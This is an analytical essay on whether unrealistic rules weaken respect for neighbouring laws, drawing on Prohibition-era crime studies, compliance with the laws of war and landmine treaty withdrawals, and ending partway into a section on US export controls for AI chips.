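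Prison figures are the closest thing to a count of offences against other laws. In June 1921 the federal government held at most 5,268 prisoners with sentences of more than a year. By June 1930 it held 14,115, of whom 12,332 were in the five main federal prisons. Of the prisoners in those five prisons, 4,296 had broken liquor laws. The other 8,036 were serving long sentences for other offences, and they alone outnumbered all long-term federal prisoners in 1921 by about 50%.

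More than half of the 8,036 offenders had broken either the drug laws or the federal law on stolen cars. Congress had passed the stolen-car law only in 1919, and Americans owned far more cars in 1930 than in 1921, so there is a more ordinary explanation for much of what a critic of Prohibition could read as a wave of other crime. The figures do suggest that liquor cases had not stopped the federal courts from imprisoning other offenders.

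Overloaded federal courts also had little to do with ordinary theft or assault, because the states policed and tried those crimes. Prohibition may have diverted only modest state resources from them. Owens (2009), in *Are underground markets really more violent?*, notes that when the amendment passed, only six states set aside any money to enforce it. A state that spent nothing extra on enforcement was not taking money away from burglary cases, although its police may still have spent time on liquor cases instead.

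In a 2011 draft of his paper, García-Jimeno lists the diversion of police from other crimes as one reason stricter enforcement of a ban could increase crime overall, an idea he takes from earlier economists. To test it, a researcher would need to know how many burglaries a city's police left unsolved before and after they started chasing bootleggers, and the Commission had no such figures.

### Bribes and illegal searches

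Corruption is the report's clearest example of breaking one law leading to breaking another. Bribery was a separate crime, and the laws against it applied to the same police, prosecutors and agents who were supposed to enforce Prohibition.

The Wickersham Commission cited a decade of court decisions from across the country, including conspiracy cases that sometimes involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities. It said corruption had appeared in services once "above suspicion". US marshals, who carry out federal court orders, had been widely trusted until recently, but some were failing to deliver orders closing illegal bars, and some were protecting bootleggers.

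The commissioners judged that corruption was more extensive in the 1920s than before, and they thought the main cause was the profit in illegal liquor, which salaries could not match. But they did not blame the ban for all of it. They said there had been plenty of corruption in the liquor trade before 1920, and that corrupt periods often follow wars.

Suppose a smuggler buys a truckload of whiskey in Canada for $1,000 and sells it in the United States for $5,000. He can bribe a border guard with $500 on every trip and still keep most of his profit. The guard may respect the law in general as much as he ever did, and take the bribe because $500 is hard to refuse.

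The smuggler's profit margin depends on enforcement. If nobody guarded the border, competition among smugglers would push the price of whiskey down towards what they paid for it, and nobody would need to bribe a guard. So a rule that officials enforce badly probably leads to more bribery than one they ignore completely. This is hard to reconcile with the usual complaint about dead laws, which is that neglect does the damage.

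Officials also broke other laws in their eagerness to enforce Prohibition. Agents carried out many searches and seizures without good grounds, and judges threw out the cases. The commissioners blamed poorly chosen agents and some supporters' belief that constitutional rights should give way to enforcement. Some supporters publicly approved of killings and lawless raids.

Enforcers who took Prohibition very seriously broke a neighbouring norm, the legal limit on searches. A strict rule can therefore do harm even when nobody loses respect for the law, because zealous officials may break other rules to enforce it.

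### Unequal enforcement and open contempt

Prohibition fell harder on the poor. The Commission said it was easier to stop the sale of beer, which working men drank, than to keep the wealthy from drinking at home and in their clubs. It was also much easier to close a small illegal bar than a large hotel with influential owners. Rich people could generally buy pure liquor, while poorer people risked being poisoned by reworked industrial alcohol. The government also collected income tax from bootleggers, which many citizens took as a kind of licence.

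An exception in the law let people make "nonintoxicating" cider and fruit juice at home but did not say how much alcohol that allowed. Juries had to decide case by case, so in practice officials could not stop people from making wine, although brewing beer at home was still a crime. Companies then sold wine-making materials in huge quantities with elaborate advertising. The commissioners called the provision an invitation to hypocrisy and evasion and wanted to bring it into line with the rest of the law.

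Administration was erratic as well. In eleven years Congress made important changes to the law four times, and the government reorganised the central enforcement body twice. Politicians got jobs for their friends and interfered with permits for industrial alcohol. This is a strong example of the unfair treatment that, in Tom Tyler's view, makes people lose respect for authorities.

But all this shows people resenting and evading Prohibition itself. The Commission said that such resentment made the ban harder to enforce, and that states which refused to cooperate were "infecting others", but in both cases people were breaking the ban on alcohol.

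The Wickersham Commission came closer to the wider claim, that Prohibition weakened obedience to other laws, when it discussed the example set by people who broke the ban. It worried about children and employees who saw otherwise law-abiding adults openly break the law by drinking, and about workers who saw their neighbours grow rich from bootlegging. It conceded that manners had loosened since the First World War and that very large numbers of people had obeyed the ban throughout. The commission did not say what the children and employees went on to do.

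John D. Rockefeller, who had strongly supported Prohibition, came to believe that "respect for the law has been greatly lessened" and that crime had reached a level never seen before. García-Jimeno quotes him as typical of supporters who changed their minds. Such an admission from a former supporter is stronger evidence than the same complaint from a brewer. But Rockefeller had no better crime figures than the Commission. Economists have since tested his claim about crime.

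### Murder as a stand-in for crime

Lacking crime statistics, the economists use death certificates, which record homicides. Owens points out that murder rose and fell almost in step with other violent crime in the United States between 1973 and 2006 (a correlation of about 0.93). Murder is therefore a fair guide to violence, but a much poorer guide to shoplifting or tax evasion.

The published homicide rate climbed until 1933 and then fell. Most of the climb came from changes in which states were counted, so it is weaker evidence against Prohibition than it looks. Only ten states reported deaths to the Census Bureau in 1900, and every state did so only by 1933. The states that joined shortly before Prohibition had especially high murder rates. If states with 10 million people and 5 murders per 100,000 are joined by states with another 10 million people and 10 murders per 100,000, the published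 rate rises from 5 to 7.5 even though no place has become more dangerous.

Owens avoided this problem by following each state from 1900 to 1936. Thirty-two states restricted alcohol at different dates before the federal ban, and a few kept their restrictions after 1933, so she could compare states that had just gone dry with states that had not.

| What Owens took into account | Homicide rate when alcohol was restricted |
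|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% higher |
| Lasting differences between states | 22% higher |
| Also the growth of cities | About 8% higher |
| Also schooling, race, immigration and age | About 7% higher, which could be chance |
| Also changes that affected every state in the same year | About 1% higher, which could easily be chance |

The last estimate has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so it doesn't rule out a moderate rise. Suicides, gun deaths and violent deaths overall didn't clearly increase either. Owens concludes that the growth of cities and changes in the population explain most of the trend in murder.

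One of her results bears on rules that lack public support. In states that let people import alcohol or make it for their own use, homicide rose more after the law passed if the vote had been close. She found no such pattern in states with outright bans. If unpopularity were the main problem, the pattern should have been at least as clear under these stricter laws.

### Cities that did not choose the ban

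States that went dry early were often rural and Protestant, so their experience may not be a good guide to places that hated the ban. Livingston's *Murder and the Black Market* covers 64 large cities from 1911 to 1929. Only two, both in Massachusetts, had voted to go dry on their own. State or national law forced the ban on the others, so its timing is unlikely to reflect local crime. These cities are also a good place to look for the effects of an unrealistic rule, because their voters had rejected it.

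In a simple before-and-after comparison across all the cities, homicide was lower under Prohibition by about 3.5 per 100,000 people, against an average of 9. This does not support the critics. When Livingston used only cities with complete records, the drop was about 2 and could have been due to chance. He suspects that part of the drop was temporary, because bootleggers needed time to get organised.

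Livingston then estimated how many homicides were associated with a given amount of drinking, which he measured by arrests for drunkenness between 1914 and 1925. Every 100,000 extra arrests were associated with about 113 more homicides while alcohol was legal and 169 under the ban. A city of a million people with the average arrest rate would make about 15,600 such arrests a year. By his estimates, that many arrests would be associated with about 18 homicides under legal sale and 26 under the ban. The ban would have to cut arrests by a third, to about 10,400, to bring the number of homicides back to 18.

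Between 1914 and 1925, Boston's arrest rate fell by 41% and its murder rate fell from 3.8 to 3.3. In Chicago, the arrest rate rose by 37% and the murder rate rose from 10 to 15.1.

However, drunkenness arrests are an unreliable measure of drinking because they also depend on policing. Many people moved from saloons to private homes, where police were less likely to find them drunk, and some officers took bribes to look away. Either change would reduce arrests more than drinking, raising the number of homicides per arrest even if alcohol had not become more dangerous.

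### When people learned what enforcement cost

García-Jimeno attributes a 15% rise in homicide to the enforcement of Prohibition. In his model, each city's residents vote on how hard to enforce the ban. They differ in how wrong they think drinking is and in whether they expect the ban to reduce crime. They watch the murder rate, revise their expectations and choose more or less enforcement. He fitted the model to city data on homicide, drunkenness arrests and police spending from 1911 to 1936.

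In the 2011 draft, people start out very optimistic about the ban, whatever their moral views. Then enforcement raises the murder rate, and support falls. Cities ease enforcement, and the alcohol market recovers. According to the draft, the alcohol supply is lowest roughly three years into the ban, at about 35% below its normal level.

Homicide connected with Prohibition was higher where enforcement was stronger. García-Jimeno offers several reasons, including that a crackdown drives out the more peaceful sellers first. If he is right, failing to enforce the ban did not cause the killings, and cities that gave up on it were choosing less violence along with more drinking.

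The 15% estimate depends on the model, because the ban covered every American city after 1920 and left none for comparison. If something else made cities more violent in the 1920s, the estimate could reflect that rather than enforcement.

### What happened when alcohol became legal again

The end of the ban gives a cleaner comparison than its beginning because places lifted it at different times. Most cities allowed alcohol sales within two years of 1933, but some states and counties stayed dry. In the December 2020 version of their paper, Jacks and colleagues followed 946 cities of fewer than 400,000 people from 1933 to 1936 and found that homicide fell by 14.7% in cities that allowed alcohol sales, compared with cities that stayed dry.

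In the version revised in May 2023, Jacks and colleagues replace that number with a finding of no discernible effect on homicide in the same kind of comparison. The most likely reason is a change in how they handled small towns. In 38% of the yearly records, a city had no homicides at all. The earlier version used logarithms, and since zero has no logarithm, the economists had added one death to every count. This distorts small numbers. If a town goes from two murders to one, murders fall by half, but adding one to each count turns this into a fall from three to two, or a third. The revised version uses a method that can handle zeros directly.

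They also followed 360 larger cities from 1928 to 1939, where homicide does seem to have dropped by about 15% for two or three years after the ban ended. They note that this is close to García-Jimeno's figure. Still, they trust the larger sample more, partly because new antibacterial drugs spread unevenly from 1937 and could have affected later death rates.

Their firmest finding is that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6% where alcohol became legal, probably because fewer people drank poisoned liquor. They estimate that this saved about 3,300 lives a year in the cities. But they had earlier found that repeal led to about 4,500 extra infant deaths a year. On those two estimates, the ban was still saving lives on balance when it ended, even though large numbers of people were breaking it.

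### Why the estimates disagree

The studies differ less than their headline numbers suggest.

| Study | Data | What it compares | Homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens | States, 1900 to 1936 | Before and after state restrictions | No clear change |
| Livingston | 64 cities, 1911 to 1929 | Before and after the ban | Lower or unchanged overall, but higher per drunkenness arrest |
| García-Jimeno | Cities, 1911 to 1936 | Effect of enforcement, from a model | 15% higher |
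| Jacks and colleagues | 946 cities, 1933 to 1936 | Cities that went wet and cities that stayed dry | No discernible change |
| Jacks and colleagues | 360 larger cities, 1928 to 1939 | Years before and after going wet | About 15% lower for two or three years after the ban |

A ban on alcohol affects violence in two opposite ways. People drink less and get into fewer drunken fights, but sellers can no longer take disputes to court, so some settle them with guns. A study of total violence can therefore find a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which effect was larger in the places it covers. Livingston's per-arrest figure is meant to hold drinking constant, so it mainly reflects the second effect. García-Jimeno's estimate is about enforcement.

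The studies also cover different laws. Only 13 of the 32 state laws in Owens's study were outright bans. She can't separate the federal ban's effect from everything else that changed in the 1920s, because the ban took effect in every state at once.

I put the most weight on the plain comparisons, which mostly show little net change, but a rise of 10 or 15% in the larger cities for some years is still quite possible.

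### Bootleggers and ordinary citizens

Owens puts the average homicide rate between 1900 and 1936 at 7.3 per 100,000 people a year. If the highest estimate, a 15% rise, is correct, that means roughly one extra killing a year for every 100,000 people. This is a serious harm, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether other residents cheated on their taxes or stole from their employers.

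People who say that Prohibition brought the law into disrepute mean that a shopkeeper who drank in speakeasies became more willing to cheat on his taxes. A bootlegger who shoots a rival also breaks another law, and that counts as spillover if the ban led him to do it. But he shoots because the rival has stolen his whiskey and he can't call the police, and he would have the same problem even if everyone thought the ban was wise.

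Killings unrelated to alcohol would be better evidence that Prohibition weakened respect for other laws, and there is a hint of such evidence from Chicago. Owens cites a study of the city's police records by Asbridge and Weerasinghe, which found that homicides the police did not connect with alcohol explain much of the variation in the murder rate. A general loss of respect for law might produce that pattern, but so might the city's rapid growth, the kind of explanation Owens favours. A study of one city is not enough to separate the two explanations.

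None of these studies counts thefts, frauds or unpaid taxes, so none isolates the effect of Prohibition on ordinary people's obedience to other laws. The belief in such an effect rests on the judgment of people who lived through the period, such as Rockefeller and the commissioners. They may have been right, but fast-growing cities, a post-war change in manners and, by 1931, the Depression could also explain what they saw.

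Comparing Livingston's cities could be one way to look for this effect. Seattle and Portland went dry after state-wide popular votes, several years before San Francisco did in 1920. If breaking the alcohol law made people careless about other laws, theft by people outside the liquor trade should have risen in Seattle and Portland during those years, compared with San Francisco. Arrest records would be unreliable, because police who were busy with bootleggers might have arrested fewer thieves. Shops' and insurers' records of losses would be better, if any survive. The First World War would still complicate the comparison, since it drew young men out of all three cities in the same years, possibly in unequal numbers.

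## Whether unrealistic rules of war weaken the realistic ones

Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva who used to work for the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote in 2011 that unrealistic rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how states and armed groups fight wars, "tend to undermine the willingness to respect even the realistic rules". If he is right, unrealistic rules could weaken respect for the bans on killing prisoners and attacking civilians, which are among the realistic ones.

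### Rules that only a state can meet

Sassòli's case rests mainly on civil wars. The law of war binds rebels as well as the government, though often only the government has courts, prisons and lawmakers. An article in all four Geneva Conventions forbids either side to sentence anyone without a trial before a proper court. Suppose a rebel commander catches one of his men looting. He probably has to punish the man to stop the looting. But Sassòli (2007), in *The Implementation of International Humanitarian Law*, asks what legislation a clandestine group could base a fair trial on. If the commander punishes the man without a fair trial, he breaks the rule, but if he lets him go, more villagers will probably lose their property.

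An impossible rule can lead a commander to neglect a neighbouring norm, much as the US Army's training requirements led officers to file false reports. This can happen even if the commander respects the law as much as before.

In 2011 Sassòli proposed scaling a group's obligations to its capacity. Every group would have to obey the basic prohibitions, and duties that need institutions, such as those on courts and detention, would grow with the group's means. He had already argued that the law of war has to be realistic for the people who fight, while criminal law can ignore what suits criminals. This is because criminal law has police and judges to enforce it, whereas the law of war depends mostly on the parties applying it to themselves.

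Rebels also have less to gain from obeying. A soldier captured in a war between states becomes a prisoner of war, and his captors can't punish him for killing enemy soldiers. A rebel who has killed only soldiers can still face a murder charge.

Sassòli doubted armed groups' promises to respect treaties with some 500 articles, so he recommended that they adopt a two-page code of conduct for the problems they actually face. In *How to develop international humanitarian law in the future?*, Sassòli (2021) went further and suggested that armed groups help develop the rules. States and armed groups would each turn a short declaration of core duties into detailed rules, publish them and review one another's records, somewhat as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate change.

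### The same rules for both sides

The main objection to a sliding scale is that an army is unlikely to accept stricter limits than its enemy. Diplomats faced this objection in the 1970s while drafting an addition to the Geneva Conventions. One draft let members of resistance movements blend in with civilians except during military operations, but required government soldiers to stand out at all times. Several delegations objected to the unequal treatment, and the final text gives both sides the same limited exception.

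René Provost, a law professor at McGill University, replied to Sassòli by arguing for substantive rather than formal equality, which lets the law treat parties differently when their situations differ. His later work on rebel courts casts doubt on the idea that only states can hold trials. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, for example, ran courts with their own penal code and trained their own lawyers. If some groups can do this, a rule on trials is unrealistic for a band hiding in the forest but not for a group that governs a city.

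More recent legal scholarship separates two meanings of equality between the parties. The first requires each side to apply the law whether or not its cause is just. The second requires the rules to be identical for both sides, unless one side agrees to do more. On this view, lawmakers who carry a rule over from wars between states to civil wars may have to rewrite it so that rebels can follow it too. For instance, a duty to give commanders legal advisers could bind both sides as far as their means allow.

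This would come close to Sassòli's result without creating separate rules for rebels. EU lawmakers took a similar approach to error-free data in the AI Act. However, a government could also claim that it lacks the resources to comply, and during a war there is rarely a judge to check that claim.

Applying the same rules to both sides can also stop states from adopting useful ones. When states discussed new rules on detention in civil wars, some feared that regulating detention by rebels would imply that rebels had a right to detain people.

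### How disrespect could spread

The argument about armed groups explains why some rules go unmet, but for spillover Sassòli relies on a broader claim about credibility. He had written in 2007 that the perceived gap between law and conduct on some rules has "a contagious effect on other rules". He asks why anyone should always respect the ban on deliberately attacking civilians if nobody ever pays full compensation to the victims of war crimes. He adds that few commanders will risk their lives or give up a victory to be the only ones who obey.

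His examples of excessive promises come mostly from scholars, courts and the United Nations. The UN General Assembly endorsed full reparation for every victim, but no programme has ever delivered it. Scholars and the ICRC say that customary law guarantees aid workers freedom of movement, a claim they can make partly because states rarely admit to blocking aid workers.

These particular promises seem unlikely to affect an ordinary soldier, since a private who beats a prisoner has probably never heard of the UN's principles on reparation. They could more plausibly weaken respect for other rules among senior officers, who have legal advisers, and among victims, who have heard the promises and are still waiting for them to be kept. Sassòli says that victims stop believing in the law and that those who fight on their behalf then become less likely to obey it.

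Sassòli doesn't want to give up ambitious rules. Henry Dunant, whose campaign led to the first Geneva Convention, called for armies to care for wounded enemies. Armies have never fully done so, but the promise still changed how they behaved. Sassòli objects only to letting the gap between promise and practice grow too wide. He doesn't say how wide that is, which makes his claim hard to test, and he offers no measurements.

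He also thinks the public believes the gap is wider than it is. Newspapers report massacres but seldom report that a patrol took prisoners and fed them. One of his remedies is therefore to publicise obedience. He thinks even the ICRC would struggle to do this, since Palestinians, for example, would be angry if it published a list of times Israeli soldiers respected the law. If he is right about perception, part of the damage comes from news coverage, and making the rules more modest would do little to repair that part.

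### Which rules armies keep

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of a later book, Morrow measured how well states obeyed the laws of war in wars with each other from 1900 to 1991. He had already published his main findings in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He and his assistants scored how each state treated each of its enemies in areas such as prisoners, civilians and poison gas, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. The score combined how serious the breaches were with how often they happened.

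States committed no reported breach in 41% of 947 cases with evidence. In another 32%, the breaches were minor, or serious but infrequent. Serious breaches were more common in 21%, and in 6% the state more or less ignored the rules.

The areas differ a great deal, and the difference follows who is in a position to break the rules.

| Area, from best kept to worst | Who can break the rules |
|---|---|
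| Chemical and biological weapons | Commanders who control the weapons |
| Ceasefires | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots and their superiors |
| Cultural property | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of the wounded | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of civilians | Individual soldiers |

A soldier needs to be supplied with gas to use it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The rules at the bottom of the table are therefore the hardest to enforce, though most are easy enough to follow, since not shooting a prisoner takes no special equipment. If realism is judged by enforcement capacity, some of the most basic rules of war are among the least realistic.

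The ranking is rougher than it looks because it counts each pair of enemies equally. A short war between two small states affects the result as much as the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. This may help explain why aerial bombing, which killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War, ranks above the treatment of the wounded.

Apart from the type of rule, the enemy's behaviour mattered most. In more than half of 1,066 comparisons, the two sides had the same level of obedience on a four-level scale, and in more than 90% they were no more than one level apart. Morrow estimates that once one side first broke a rule, there was a 95% chance that the other would break it within a month. Some of these second breaches would have happened anyway, because both armies were fighting the same battles, but their speed suggests that much of the disobedience was a response to the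 enemy.

After accounting for differences between areas of the laws of war, Morrow found that ratification by both sides made each respond more strongly to the other's breaches and modestly improved compliance. The raw figures show little difference, with no reported breach by states in 42% of cases where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39% of the rest. But they combine areas with very different records, and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. Democracies behaved better when they had ratified a treaty, and democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group, partly because of their bombing campaigns.

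This casts some doubt on the idea that states obey the law of war out of general respect for it, because a democracy that cared about the principles would presumably follow them whether or not it had signed the treaty.

### Whether disobedience moves from rule to rule

Morrow also asked whether breaches of one rule tend to accompany breaches of another, as spillover would imply. He predicted how well each state would behave in each area from its enemy's conduct there and its other circumstances. Then he checked whether states that behaved worse than predicted in one area faced enemies that behaved worse than predicted in another. A state might, for example, bomb cities because its enemy was killing prisoners.

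He found little sign of this. Of 28 possible links between one side's conduct in one area and the other side's conduct in another, five passed a loose test of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about three. Two of the five ran in the opposite direction, with worse conduct by one side going with better conduct by the other. He concludes that there are "firewalls" between the rules, so that retaliation over prisoners is mostly limited to prisoners. He adds that the evidence is weak and wouldn't reveal occasional exceptions.

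For each state's own conduct, however, 15 of the 28 links were significant, and all of them were positive. States that did unexpectedly badly on one rule tended to do so on others. The links were strongest within two groups of rules, one covering gas, bombing and conduct at sea, and the other covering civilians, prisoners and the wounded.

We would expect this pattern if Sassòli's argument is right, but as with the hundred firms, something else could cause both breaches. A government that has decided to win by any means may order its navy and its air force to ignore the rules at the same time. An army with poor discipline will mistreat civilians, prisoners and wounded enemies alike. Morrow suggests explanations of this kind for the two groups, and neither requires one rule's failure to cause another's.

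The way he built the data may also have exaggerated the links in the second group. Where historians had left no information, his team gave a state the same default score for its treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded. The team used some of these default scores when there was evidence about the enemy. In much of his analysis, he gave less weight to poorly documented cases, which should limit the problem. A historian's general verdict that an army was brutal could also have influenced the scores in all three areas.

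The timing of breaches is slightly more informative. The daily risk that a state would break a rule for the first time fell by more than half in the first month of a war. If breaking one rule weakened others, that risk might instead have risen as broken rules accumulated. The fall suggests that states often enter a war already willing to break certain rules. It doesn't rule out spillover, because the worst offenders break their rules early and drop out of the count, so the remaining states are more restrained. A stronger test would use the same dates to check whether a state that breaks one rule becomes more likely to break another soon afterwards.

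Even a perfect answer would cover only wars between states. Morrow's data therefore leave out rebel groups, the fighters for whom Sassòli thinks the law is least realistic. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the finished book, Chilton points out that most recent wars have taken place within countries, and that nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so an enemy can no longer learn much from ratification.

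### The submarine rules of 1936

A 1936 rule on submarine warfare is a good test of whether breaking one rule leads to breaking the rules around it, because nearly every major navy broke it. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close.

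Submarine captains could hardly follow this rule. Their boats had little room for extra people and relied on staying hidden. A captain who surfaced to give a warning exposed his boat to any guns on the merchant ship, and the ship's radio operator could call for help. The rule also hurt some navies more than others. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, notes that a state can gain from ignoring a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if the enemy then ignores it too. Germany had a great deal to gain from ignoring this one because it relied on submarines to cut off Britain's supplies.

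Germany waged unrestricted submarine war against British shipping, and the British and their allies did the same to Italian shipping. The United States adopted the practice against Japan shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Morrow, it did so even though its own supply ships in the Pacific were vulnerable, and Japan rarely used its submarines against them.

After the war the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. The judges declined to convict him for attacking armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had broken the 1936 agreement because his submarines sank neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared off limits. They did not let this breach affect his sentence, citing a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between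 Denmark and Norway, and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific from the first day. Dönitz got ten years in prison on other grounds.

The judges said the rule was still law but attached no penalty to breaking it. Punishing only Dönitz would have been a double standard, since the victors had done the same thing.

At least one neighbouring norm, the ban on killing survivors, held up better. Submarines seldom fired on survivors in the water, though there were exceptions, including some in the Pacific. The Nuremberg judges found too little evidence that Dönitz had ordered such killings. After the crew of a German submarine shot at survivors of the Greek steamer *Peleus* in 1944, a British military court convicted five of the men and sentenced the captain to death. Both this ban and the 1936 agreement concerned the crews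 of sunken ships, and the same captains had to follow both. But the ban only required them to refrain from killing, which did not usually put the submarine at risk.

The duty to rescue survivors fared worse. A 1907 treaty required navies to search for shipwrecked people after a battle, as far as military interests allowed. In the first winter of the war, German submarine crews were ordered to rescue nobody. Some still helped survivors. In September 1942 a submarine that had sunk the British liner *Laconia* took hundreds of people on board or in tow and displayed a Red Cross flag, but an American bomber attacked it. Dönitz then banned rescues outright.

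The danger of staying on the surface explains the failure of both the 1936 submarine rule and the duty to rescue, and the *Laconia* order followed directly from the American attack. This weakens the possible objection that the first failure caused the second. Britain, Germany and the United States all ignored the submarine rule and bombed cities, but none used its stocks of poison gas on the battlefield against the others. Fear of retaliation in kind probably restrained them more than respect for the law, which fits Morrow's idea of firewalls.

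### Leaving the landmine treaty

States that find a rule unrealistic can sometimes withdraw from it openly. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines lets members leave with six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

In the speech *International humanitarian law only as strong as leaders' will to uphold it*, ICRC president Spoljaric (2025) called the withdrawals a fracture in the global commitment to ban these mines and said they could endanger lives and undo decades of progress. She gave the example of Thailand, where mines killed or injured 350 people between 1999 and 2001 but 24 in 2011, after the country joined the treaty and began clearing its land.

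By the definitions used so far, these withdrawals are different from disobedience. The five states left the treaty instead of ignoring it while bound by it, so there was no compliance gap. If they had thought treaties meant nothing, they could have laid mines without withdrawing. They had kept the ban for years, but it came to look unrealistic to them because a more dangerous neighbour was not bound by it.

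The five states' record on other treaties is mixed. Lithuania's exit from the treaty banning cluster munitions took effect in March 2025, but it gave notice of that exit before it gave notice on landmines, so leaving the landmine treaty can't have caused it. The other four had never joined the cluster munitions treaty. All five remained in the Geneva Conventions and in an older agreement that restricts how states may use landmines without banning them.

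Lithuania's first exit might have made the later ones easier for its own politicians and for its neighbours. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a simpler explanation, because it made every weapon that might slow an army look more valuable. Telling the two explanations apart would require countries that faced the same threat but had not seen a neighbour leave a weapons treaty, and few countries on Russia's border fit that description.

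Ukraine had a harder choice, because under the landmine treaty a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Here an unrealistic rule does seem to have weakened a neighbouring one, the rule about how to leave. The exit clause was meant to stop states from dropping the ban when they most wanted to, but it left Ukraine no way to leave under the treaty's own terms during the war. A treaty that lets states leave with notice may therefore lose members but still protect the principle that members keep their word.

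### Double standards

Many people who think respect for the law of war is declining blame powerful states rather than overly ambitious rules. They say these states break the rules, or excuse allies who do, and that everyone else notices. Spoljaric argued that when the world tolerates unrestrained aggression in one conflict, it signals to armies and armed groups that it is acceptable elsewhere. She also blamed a mentality of "total victory". *Humanitarian crisis deepening amid global conflicts, says ICRC president* (Gsteiger, 2026) reports her view that protecting civilians in Gaza and Ukraine requires, above all, political will that is missing.

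Spoljaric (2026), in *At 77, the Geneva Conventions remain indispensable to humanity and global stability*, describes the conventions as a commitment to universal red lines, and she hasn't concluded that the law is too demanding. In her 2025 speech she called for a further treaty, on autonomous weapons. Sassòli, by contrast, would rather see people stress the existing rules than endlessly develop new ones.

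These statements are weak evidence that respect for the rules is declining, whatever the cause. The full title of the ICRC's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* (2026) calls those consequences "devastating and accelerating". But the ICRC counted about 130 armed conflicts in 2025, far more than in earlier decades. If the number of wars doubled and armies behaved as before, there would be roughly twice as many atrocities. Showing that respect itself is falling would require measuring compliance within wars, as Morrow did, and comparing recent wars with older ones. Even so, the ICRC sees more of these wars at first hand than almost anyone, so its impression deserves some weight.

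If unrealistic rules weaken respect for the law, disrespect should start with the rules people can't keep, but if double standards weaken it, disrespect should start with ordinary rules that some people break without consequences. Sassòli's most persuasive examples fit the double-standards explanation, because they concern the bans on torture and on attacking civilians, which are among the most realistic rules in the law of war. He writes that young people in the Middle East who believed the United States was deliberately bombing civilians in Iraq did not condemn suicide attacks on civilians, and that those convinced that the torture at Abu Ghraib prison was American policy were not shocked when Iraqi fighters took hostages.

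Sassòli describes a similar effect inside the US government. In its war with Al-Qaeda, the United States claimed the powers that the law of war gives to warring parties, but denied its prisoners at Guantánamo most of the protections. According to Sassòli, many people think this selective approach corrupted the treatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, where the United States accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in full. If they are right, the effect spilled over from one group of prisoners to another because the law was applied selectively, rather than because it demanded the impossible. He cites no study, however, and interrogators under pressure to produce intelligence might have abused prisoners in Iraq anyway.

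Breaking the rules against one enemy doesn't always spread in this way. Chilton reports that about 4% of the Western prisoners in German camps died during the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany broke the rules on a horrifying scale in the east, but this did not stop it from largely keeping them in the west. Morrow attributes its restraint in the west to both sides having ratified the treaty and expecting each other to obey it, whereas the Soviet Union had not ratified it. Nazi racial ideology is at least as important an explanation for the difference.

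The ICRC's 2018 research on restraint found that training in the law works better when it is tied to fighters' values, and that comrades and leaders strongly influence conduct. An unmet promise of compensation made in New York would be unlikely to reach a platoon through those channels. The platoon would quickly hear that the enemy was killing prisoners, and would quickly notice an officer ignoring violations.

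For these reasons, double standards have more support than excessive ambition as an explanation of why people break the realistic rules of war. Neither explanation has been tested properly, and the effect of excessive ambition has hardly been tested at all among armed groups.

Excessive ambition can also produce double standards. Sassòli says that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted war crimes so broadly that nobody could have prosecuted everyone who had committed one. A court that can try only a fraction of the guilty has to choose among them, and those it leaves out will often include people with powerful friends. Even if every choice is fair, the side with more defendants may not believe it. A broader definition of a crime means that more offenders go free for each one convicted, which gives other armies more examples of apparent favouritism to cite.

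## What the evasion of export controls does to related rules

Unlike Sassòli's rebel commander, a chip smuggler could easily obey the rule he breaks, because he only has to turn down a sale. If American controls on advanced AI chips are unrealistic, it is because officials struggle to enforce them and buyers in China don't accept them. Smuggling leaves a paper trail, so court records can show which other laws smugglers break in the process.

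### What the controls forbid

Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send the most powerful AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. A company in Malaysia that resells such a server to China needs one too. BIS investigates breaches and can impose fines, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

The US government has changed its export controls repeatedly since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cover most of the changes, and The Wire China reports the December 2025 decision.

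| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and covered more chips |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
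| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restrictions, after which China restricted H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200 |
| November 2026 | Extended the controls to remote access, added five countries and repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent banned chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies based in China more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

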